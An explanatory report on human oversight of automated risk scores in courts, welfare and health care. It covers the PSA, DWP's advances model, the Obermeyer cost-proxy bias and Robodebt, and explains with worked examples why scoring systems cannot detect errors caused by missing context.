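# Human oversight of automated risk scoring when systems cannot detect their own errors

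## What a risk score is and where people check it

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome. Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and welfare offices use them to estimate whether a claim contains an error. The records used to compute a score omit much of what matters about a person, and the system often cannot detect which of its scores are wrong. Laws and policies therefore give people the job of finding the errors. A judge or caseworker looks at the score, or at the case behind it, and decides what to do.

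The general name for this work is human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as a person's active involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. In this report, "reviewer" means the person who checks a score or a decision based on it.

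Five uses of risk scores are common. In criminal courts, judges see scores when they set bail or pass sentence. In child protection, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score since August 2016 that estimates how likely a child is to come to harm within two years. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* explains that screeners weigh the score with their own experience when deciding whether to investigate. Benefit offices score claims to choose which ones staff will check, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reported in November that US states are turning to AI to catch mistakes in food-stamp cases. Lenders score applicants on the chance that they will not repay. Employers score job candidates, and a manager can usually, in theory, overrule the result.

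### From past cases to a score

Every tool of this kind is built from past cases with recorded outcomes. A scoring model's target is the recorded outcome it is built to predict. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the model as Ŷ = f(X). X stands for the inputs, such as age, charges and criminal record, and f is the rule that turns them into a prediction, Ŷ. Y is what actually happens. Developers look for an f that brings Ŷ close to Y in the past cases.

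The target is often a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the organisation cares about. For example, a court cares about new crimes, but its records show arrests. Some facts relevant to the outcome are also not among the inputs. These facts are the context of the case, and a judge may see some of them in the courtroom.

The simplest kind of f is a points table. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide for defendants awaiting trial, came out of an analysis of about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 US jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. (APPR is the organisation that supports courts in using the tool.) The analysis yielded nine factors. APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets out the steps. For the risk of missing a court date, the software looks at four of the nine:

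- whether the person already had a charge pending at the time of the arrest
- whether they have a prior conviction
- whether they failed to appear in court in the past two years
- whether they failed to appear longer ago than that

Each factor is worth points according to how strongly it was associated with missed hearings in the data. The software adds the points and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. It adds points for seven factors, including age, to produce a second score from 1 to 6 for the chance of any new arrest. For the chance of a new violent arrest, it adds points for five factors and uses the total to determine whether a "violence flag" is present or absent. The scoring table is public, so a defence lawyer can redo the arithmetic.

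In other tools, a machine-learning program chooses f. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one for Universal Credit, a state benefit whose new claimants can request an advance before their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the program learned from the outcomes of earlier requests. It takes live data from each new claim and returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. Claimants cannot recalculate this probability because DWP withholds the model's architecture and the description of its training data.

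The two kinds are more similar than they look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Most criminal risk tools in use are of this older type. The reviewers found only one working example of advanced machine learning in the field, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

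### The threshold, and 10,000 invented claims

To act on a probability, the organisation has to choose a threshold, flag the cases that score above it, and decide what action to take on them. Whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk is, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a normative question that data cannot settle. A lower threshold catches more of the people who will reoffend but also wrongly flags more of those who will not.

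In a hypothetical example, a benefit office handles 10,000 claims and pays 500 of them wrongly, some because of fraud and some because of honest mistakes. Its tool flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong payments. The other 700 are false flags, meaning the suspected problem does not exist. The tool does not flag the remaining 200 wrong payments, which are the missed cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
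|---|---|---|---|
| Paid wrongly | 300 | 200 (missed cases) | 500 |
| Paid correctly | 700 (false flags) | 8,800 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Three percentages follow from the table:

- Share of flags that are right: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%
- Share of wrong payments found: 300 ÷ 500 = 60%
- Share of correct claims flagged: 700 ÷ 9,500 = 7.4%

Which of these rates matters depends on a person's role. An employee who reviews the flagged files will find that seven in ten are fine. The office's auditors will care more that 40% of the wrong payments go out unnoticed. A claimant who has done everything right has about a one in fourteen chance of being flagged.

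A tool whose flags are right 30% of the time does six times better than chance here, because 1,000 files picked at random would contain only about 50 wrong payments. DWP puts its Advances model at 2.9 times, on a similar comparison with a random sample. A 30% rate is realistic. DWP also scores Housing Benefit claims, and Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) used the department's own data to show that about one in three of the people under review were receiving the wrong amount, compared with two in three in the pilot.

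Overall accuracy is misleading. The hypothetical tool sorts 9,100 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 91%. A tool that flagged no claims would be 95% accurate but would miss every claim it was meant to catch.

### A wrong score and a wrong decision

It is not obvious what it means for a score of 30% to be wrong. Suppose every flagged claim in the example has a score of exactly 30%. The scores are then calibrated, meaning that about 30% of cases scored at 30% have the outcome. There are still 700 false flags, even though the tool has worked as its designers intended. Any threshold short of certainty produces false flags like these. A score can also be wrong in a more ordinary way, for example because a clerk mistyped an income or because something outside the inputs would have changed the estimate completely.

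A false flag becomes a wrong decision only if the employee who checks the file refuses the money. If the employee opens one of the 700 falsely flagged files, finds it in order and pays the claim, the flag has only delayed the claimant. For DWP's advances, the median delay is one day, according to the tool's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Nobody opens the 200 missed files, so each of them leads directly to a wrong payment.

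An employee can also approve one of the 300 correctly flagged claims. Some decisions rest on more than prediction. A judge may give a low-risk offender a harsh sentence for deterrence or retribution, so the sentence does not necessarily mean that the score was wrong.

### Scores that advise and scores that decide

A PSA score has no effect unless someone acts on it, and the tool recommends neither release nor detention. Each court system writes its own policy, called a Release Conditions Matrix, that matches scores to suggested conditions of release. The judge decides after hearing from both sides, and often also knows about the person's family, work and housing.

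Allegheny County's child protection tool produces scores from 1 to 20 and also sets some default decisions. For the highest-risk reports, the default is to "screen in", meaning investigate. For a score of 12 or below in a case where every child is at least seven years old, the default is to screen out. The county's human services department reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors can change either default and regularly do. A decision that departs from what the score recommends is an override.

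DWP uses the score from its Advances model both to refer requests for human review and to approve them automatically. If a request scores above the threshold, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines it, which the department can fairly describe as a human decision. Below the threshold, DWP approves the request automatically and typically pays on the same day, unless some other fraud control picks it out, so the score in effect determines the outcome in the claimant's favour.

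The department also distinguishes checks from investigations. In a written answer in October 2026, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister told MPs that DWP does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the Advances model, whose flags lead to a staff check before payment.

Staff can come to rely heavily on a risk score that was meant only as advice. In Durham, England, a tool called HART rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Police kept the final say but often followed the rating. The EDPS wants organisations to treat a system as automated when staff rely on it this much, regardless of how the law defines an automated decision.

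### Four points at which a person can step in

Much of the literature describes human roles by their position around a "loop". In the usual version, given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that the term comes from machine control, where signals travel back to the operator, and that this does not happen in systems for deciding about people. It is easier to classify the roles by when the person acts.

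A reviewer can form a view of the case from the file alone before seeing any score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this among the known design measures, with the software withholding its recommendation until the reviewer has committed to a judgement. At DWP, the employee who handles a flagged advance never sees the risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so the employee can infer little from receiving a file.

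When a decision is made, the reviewer has both the score and the case. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions the reviewer can hold. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot finish without them, as with a judge who must rule on parole whatever the score. A person is a "switch" if the process runs on its own but they can stop or change it. The two look alike on an organisation chart, but if the person is busy or absent, the decision waits for a gate and goes ahead without a switch.

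People can still check a decision after it is made. A claimant whom DWP refuses an advance can appeal, as with any other payment decision, or ask again. Staff can also review logs or past files every week or month. Baum and Laux point out that these periodic reviews improve how the system treats later cases but don't correct decisions already made, so reviews and appeals are poor substitutes for each other.

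Finally, people can oversee the system as a whole by choosing the target and the threshold, counting the errors, and retraining the model or switching it off. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight and add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce laws and contracts. The PSA's terms of use apply at this level. APPR (2022) forbids courts to calculate scores by hand and requires them to show the result for every factor on each report and to keep checking that the scoring is accurate.

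Some errors show up only across many cases, so an employee who sees one file at a time cannot spot them. DWP, for example, found that its model was 2.8 times as likely to flag claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, and that flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be right. The department decided to retrain the model. It also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, to look for missed cases. Institutional oversight is control over whether an organisation may use a system, and on what terms.

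### Why the safeguard is a person

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, traces the appeal of human oversight to an old dilemma in courts, welfare agencies and similar services. Staff need rules to treat everyone alike and discretion to respond to each person's circumstances, but more of one means less of the other. Scoring tools seemed to offer consistency and better predictions, often at lower cost. However, they introduced their own errors and biases, and fixed rules cannot adapt to cases their designers did not foresee.

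Having a tool advise and a person decide seemed to offer the benefits of both. Green, who surveyed 41 policy documents, describes this arrangement as the centrepiece of efforts to regulate government algorithms. DWP applies the same reasoning to its advances. It calls the fact that a human always intervenes and decides "the ultimate safeguard" for claimants, alongside other protections such as the hidden risk rating and regular fairness checks.

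## How turning behaviour into numbers removes context

A risk score reduces events in a person's life to one number. The people who build the tool choose a target, often a proxy, and code events into fixed fields. They add up or average those events over time, pool people whose records match, and divide the scores at a threshold. Each step drops facts about the person. A reviewer could recover some of them by reading the file or making a phone call, but other facts do not exist yet when the software computes the score.

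### The target and its proxy

Many US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, tools like it score about 200 million people in the US each year.

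The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is hard to measure because it depends on how the same patient would have fared without the programme, so they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Insurance records do not contain a figure for need either. The developer therefore had the model predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year instead. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but did not use race.

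Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. To test for bias, they asked whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome regardless of race. For a score R, an outcome Y, and White and Black patients W and B, the condition is:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were in worse health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

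The two results differ because patients who need care do not always receive it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients'. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, jobs and childcare, and to how doctors and Black patients interact. A more accurate model of cost would have had the same problem, since this one already predicted cost well. Arrests have a similar weakness as a proxy for crime, because they depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

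To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

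The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but changed little. The hospital gave them background information on patients above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%.

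### Fixed fields

A form can record only the answers it allows. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running US study to find out why predictions of their children's school grades had so often been wrong. One child, whom they call Hennessey, had answered a survey question at age nine about how close she felt to her mother. She chose the lowest of four options, "not very close".

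In an interview, one student described a mother who ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Once she was shaking and crying at school, and the staff did not know why. The best available model predicted a grade average of 2.71 on a scale from 1 to 4, but her actual average was 1.25. In the data, she looked the same as every other child who had ticked the same box, including those with much milder problems at home.

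Court records have similar gaps. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated all the simple decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no rules) that matched the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best tree did. They then looked for rulings that every tree got wrong, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases.

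The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these cases and could account for every one. Some contained data-entry or form errors. In others, the defendant faced charges outside the county, which the dataset did not cover, or the magistrate had mentioned a detail at the hearing that had no field. To someone who saw only the data, these rulings could have looked biased or arbitrary.

### Averaging over time: Robodebt

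An annual income figure shows how much a person earned but not when. The timing was essential for Australian benefits because the law based each fortnight's payment on the person's income in that fortnight, so that people received help when they were earning little or nothing.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services pursued supposed overpayments through a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme calculated debts by a fixed rule and did not estimate probabilities, so its output was not a risk score, but its arithmetic is simple enough to show exactly how a total can mislead.

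The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services (DHS) checked the income that people on benefits had reported. DHS took a person's annual pay from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the averaged figure was higher, DHS invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they could not, DHS demanded repayment.

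Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She reports everything correctly. The tax office has a total of A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
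| Apparent under-reporting per fortnight | none (no benefit claimed) | A$1,000 |

She appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income. Under benefit rules invented for this example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, so a fortnightly income of A$1,000 reduces it to A$150. She correctly received A$600, so DHS would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

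The errors do not cancel out. Averaging understates her income while she is working, but she gets no credit for this because she receives no benefits then. The method is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data on this for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. Almost nobody who had income while on these benefits had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, Whiteford wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

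DHS had been comparing tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the older process. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay details, and so could recover the dates missing from the annual total. Staff sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

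Robodebt removed most of this work, and its projected savings depended on doing so. A letter told recipients to explain the mismatch online, and DHS employees deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off it. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with evidence from five years earlier, although the DHS website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to old addresses.

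People who did not respond received a debt based on averaging. So did many who logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct for the year as a whole. Nobody had warned them how DHS would use it. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Some staff saw the problem early. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained that her department wanted staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

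The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its overview in Tasmanian Times describes missed chances to stop it. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted officials' untrue explanations and reported that the system followed the legislation. Tribunal members overturned individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but the Department of Human Services fixed only those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings.

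The Australian government abandoned Robodebt's income-averaging method in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that when government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules and give people a clear way to seek review.

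In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. In June, a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

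### People who look alike on paper

A model predicts a person's outcome from the outcomes of people with similar records. Lundberg and colleagues call people "observationally identical" if they have the same value on every input. A given model produces the same prediction for all of them, and the best possible prediction is the group's average outcome. The researchers split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

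E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[V(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y and X are the outcome and the inputs, as before, and f̂ is the model's prediction rule. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical inputs. Developers can reduce it only by changing the task, for example by adding inputs, and not by improving the algorithm. The second term is the learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with those inputs. Training on more past cases makes it smaller.

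A score of 30% therefore describes a group of claims. If all 1,000 flagged claims in the benefit office example had identical inputs, no model using those inputs could distinguish the 300 wrong payments from the 700 false flags.

The interviews showed how people who look identical in the data can differ. The inputs covered each child's life from birth to age nine, and the outcome was their grades at 15, so the inputs could not include anything that happened in between. When Bella was between nine and 15, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but in the term when the study recorded his grades he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His average was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15. His mother banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

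The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 for Lola, but her actual average was 3.75. While her mother was involved in illegal activity, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. A survey could have asked about this neighbour. Lola's grandparents gave her an address in a better school district and later a home.

Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of additional questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The facts that made a difference were particular to each child. One boy's landlord, for instance, built a gym in the basement so that the boy could pursue his interest in fitness. Each new input also divides people into smaller groups, whose averages are harder to estimate. The researchers, who had data on 2,121 children to learn from, calculate that even a model with only 1,000 inputs, considered singly and in pairs, has 500,500 quantities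 to estimate.

A person's score also depends on which past cases the developers happened to use. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models for a selective US university that predicted which applicants it would admit. The models had the same inputs and similar overall accuracy, but the researchers trained them on slightly different historical data. More than 70% of applicants were in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other.

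### The cut at a threshold

A threshold then reduces the score to a yes or a no. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration by the care programme. A patient at the 96.9th percentile and one at the 97.1th are almost equally likely to be expensive, but only the second qualifies automatically. Patients at the 97.1th and 99.9th percentiles both qualify, although their scores are further apart. Below the 55th percentile, the system did not prompt the doctor at all, even if the doctor knew something about the patient that the claims data did not show.

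The threshold also affects how much context staff have time to restore. Before Robodebt, DHS selected the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year. The new scheme set out to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, 14 times as many. Many of the mismatches were small or had innocent explanations. Compliance officers could not have investigated each one in the old way without a huge increase in staff.

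### How far lives can be predicted

The most direct evidence on the limits of prediction comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest that produced the predictions for Hennessey and the other children. Its data came from a study that has followed thousands of families with children born around 2000 in 20 large US cities. Researchers surveyed parents, children and teachers repeatedly, which gave contestants 12,942 inputs covering each child's life up to age nine.

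The organisers released the age-15 outcomes for some of the families and held back the rest. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), 160 teams submitted predictions. Some built their models on social theory and others let software search through the inputs. There were six outcomes:

- the child's grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the household's material hardship
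- whether the family faced eviction
- whether the main caregiver lost a job
- whether the main caregiver took job training

The organisers scored each entry on the families they had held back, using this measure:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the released data. Predicting the average for everyone would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. The best score for grades was 0.19. Salganik and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported in 2020 that the best score was about 0.2 for material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark with four inputs.

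The *InterModel Vigorish* paper points out that R² is hard to compare across outcomes that differ in how common they are. In the released data, only 6% of families had faced eviction, while 21% had a caregiver who had lost a job. A tool with a low R² can also still be useful. The hypothetical benefit tool's flags are right six times as often as random picks, yet its R² is only about 0.15 if each claim's prediction is the error rate in its group. The tool can help an office decide which files to open first, but it is wrong about most of the people it flags.

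The Challenge also set a harder task than some public bodies face. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to usually be hard to predict, except perhaps when the time horizon is very short or when the same outcome in the past is a good guide to the future. A court with a record of someone's past hearings may be better placed to predict whether they will attend one next month than a researcher is to predict an outcome six years ahead. Government databases cover many more people than surveys do, but the information in them may be less useful for prediction. Lundberg and colleagues regard their value as an open empirical question.

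Language models offer another way to recover context, because they can use text that does not fit into fields. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and educational outcomes. The predictions were nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, those based on genetic data or expert assessment. This is evidence that ordinary text contains information that coded data can miss.

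The study is weaker evidence about risk scoring. An essay is a sample of a person's verbal ability, which bears directly on how well they do in education, but it is less clear that an essay would help predict a parent's death or an eviction. The study also cautions that its results may not hold for today's pupils. A language model could find Lola's neighbour in a caseworker's notes if someone had written about her, but it could not have found Charles's term in the basement in anything written when he was nine.

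### Meehl and the broken leg

Knowing the context does not necessarily make a person's predictions better than a formula's. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgements with simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would do well in training or return to prison. The rules matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. They did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which one would expect to provide the most context.

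One explanation is consistency, since a formula gives a prior conviction the same weight every time, while a person's judgement varies with mood, fatigue and the previous case. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found that a magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. A defendant's chance of release depended heavily on which magistrate was sitting that day, though the study did not test which rulings led to better outcomes.

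Context can also bring in prejudice. Obermeyer and colleagues cite psychological research showing that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in intelligence and pain tolerance. A doctor who adjusts a score because of such impressions may believe they are adding context. Kleinberg and colleagues, cited by Lundberg and colleagues, estimate that replacing judges with a model in bail decisions could reduce the number of people in pretrial detention by 40%, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities.

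Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg and is in a cast. The formula has no input for broken legs, and its developers could not easily have added one because too few people in the past data had them. The new fact still settles the question, because anyone can check it and its effect on the outcome is obvious without statistics.

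However, people treat minor details as if they were as decisive as a broken leg. Suppose the formula predicts that 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 do. Ten of the other 100 have broken legs. A reviewer who overrides the prediction for only those ten raises the number of correct predictions to 910. If the reviewer also overrides it for 50 people who merely seem tired, and about 45 of them go anyway, the number falls to about 870, below the 900 the formula got right without review.

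A broken leg therefore has to be a specific, verifiable fact that decisively changes the prediction. A charge in another county or a payslip can meet that standard. The woman in the Robodebt example could have cleared her debt by showing when she was paid, and before 2015 a compliance officer could have asked her employer.

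## Why a scoring system cannot see its own errors

A caseworker can ask for a payslip when a score looks odd, but a scoring system has only its inputs. Any confidence measure it produces comes from those same inputs, so how much it can detect depends on what went wrong.

### Five kinds of error

The table sorts errors by their cause, using the invented benefit office as the example.

| Kind of error | Example | Signal inside the system | Who could notice |
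|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | A clerk enters a weekly wage as a monthly one | Only if the value is missing, unreadable or in conflict with another | The claimant, or anyone with the payslip |
| Wrong target | The records count late paperwork as a wrong payment | None | Someone who compares the target with the office's purpose |
| Missing context | The form has no field for irregular shifts | None | The claimant, the employer, or a caseworker who asks |
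| Changed world | A new law changes which payments are wrong | Unusual inputs, if the change affects inputs; otherwise none until new outcomes arrive | Policy staff, or analysts who track outcomes |
| Chance | Two people in the same situation act differently | A middling score, which suggests how many errors to expect but not which cases | Nobody in advance |

The list leaves out learning error, which developers can reduce by training on more past cases.

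Software is best at catching wrong input data. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties where the state's software produced no score for people whose out-of-state records it could not read, which is at least a visible failure. Arithmetic can expose other mistakes, but only when a wrong figure conflicts with another figure. On a bank statement, for example, each balance should equal the previous one plus credits minus debits. Even then, a failed check does not show where the mistake arose, because the original document may itself be inconsistent, as Lonkar (2026) points out in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*.

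Finding no errors in a sample is weak evidence that errors are rare unless the sample is large. Lonkar calculates that an office would have to check about 2,995 independent entries and find every one correct to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong.

Testing doesn't reveal a wrong target because developers test a model against the same target it learned from. The hospital tool that predicted costs instead of health needs did well on such a test. Prison records have a subtler version of the problem. RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, explain that courts are slow, so some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. A database that counted every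 return as a new offence would mislabel them. To label past cases correctly, the researchers turned the legal rules into software and had specialists at Catalonia's justice department correct samples of its output until the software and the specialists agreed.

A change in the world can make a model's scores wrong while its inputs look the same. Suppose a new law lets people earn more before their benefit falls. The next day's claims look like the previous day's, but fewer of them are wrong, and the model still scores them at 30%. Only new outcomes can reveal the problem, and they may take years. RisCanvi's target covers five years after release, so the outcomes for people released in 2019 were not complete until 2024.

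Staff label RisCanvi's outcomes by hand and irregularly, so the tool often lacks recent training data. When Singh and Castillo labelled the 2019 releases and treated the tool's output as a yes-or-no prediction, it was right 71.5% of the time but missed 84% of the people who reoffended. A tool that rated everyone low risk would have been right about 71% of the time. Revealing this weakness required outcome data. RisCanvi had also missed about 85% of reoffenders among people released between 2010 and 2014, so the weakness was not a result of recent change.

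### Same inputs, different risks

Missing context is the hardest kind of error to detect from inside, and the reason is mathematical. Let x stand for a person's recorded inputs, u for the context that the inputs leave out, and Y = 1 for a wrong payment. The model estimates P(Y=1 | x), the share of wrong payments among people with inputs x. The person's risk given the context as well is P(Y=1 | x, u). The model's estimate, at its best, is an average of these fuller risks over everyone with the same inputs:

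P(Y=1 | x) = Σ P(u | x) × P(Y=1 | x, u), summed over all values of u

Suppose the office's 1,000 flagged claims have identical inputs and all score 30%. The tool flagged them because the claimants' reported income jumps from month to month. Half of the claimants work irregular shifts, which explains the jumps, but the form does not ask about shifts. Only 10% of the shift workers' claims are wrong, compared with 50% of the other claims.

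| | Claims | Wrong payments | False flags | Share wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shifts | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 30% |
| Others | 500 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% | 30% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, yet it is 20 percentage points off for every one of the 1,000 claimants.

Suppose the developers add a confidence measure, c. The software computes c from x, so two claimants with the same x get the same c(x), however sophisticated the formula. The software could add a random number to each result, but that number would be unrelated to anyone's shifts.

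The same example shows why the system cannot separate missing context from chance. The variance of the outcome among people with the same inputs has two parts:

V(Y | x) = E[V(Y | x, u) | x] + V(P(Y=1 | x, u) | x)

0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04

Of the total variation of 0.21, 0.04 comes from not knowing who worked irregular shifts, and 0.17 would remain even if the office knew. A model that has only x can estimate the total but not this split. If the office knew who worked irregular shifts, it could check only the 500 claimants who did not and find 250 of the 300 wrong payments with half the work.

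Developers sometimes check calibration separately for men and women, or for each age group. This is worth doing, but a claimant cannot learn from it what a score means for her. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, observes that each person belongs to many groups, and that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them. For any other predictor, someone could define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong. A 58-year-old woman who works night shifts is a woman, a person over 50 and a shift worker, and the rate of wrong payments may differ across those three groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such rates the reference class problem.

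Doctors' decisions suggest that people sometimes have the information a score is missing. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals can score such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which has nine inputs. The researchers sorted the patients into 669 groups. Patients in the same group had identical values on all nine inputs, so no formula using only those inputs could tell them apart. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still carried some information about who later suffered a serious complication.

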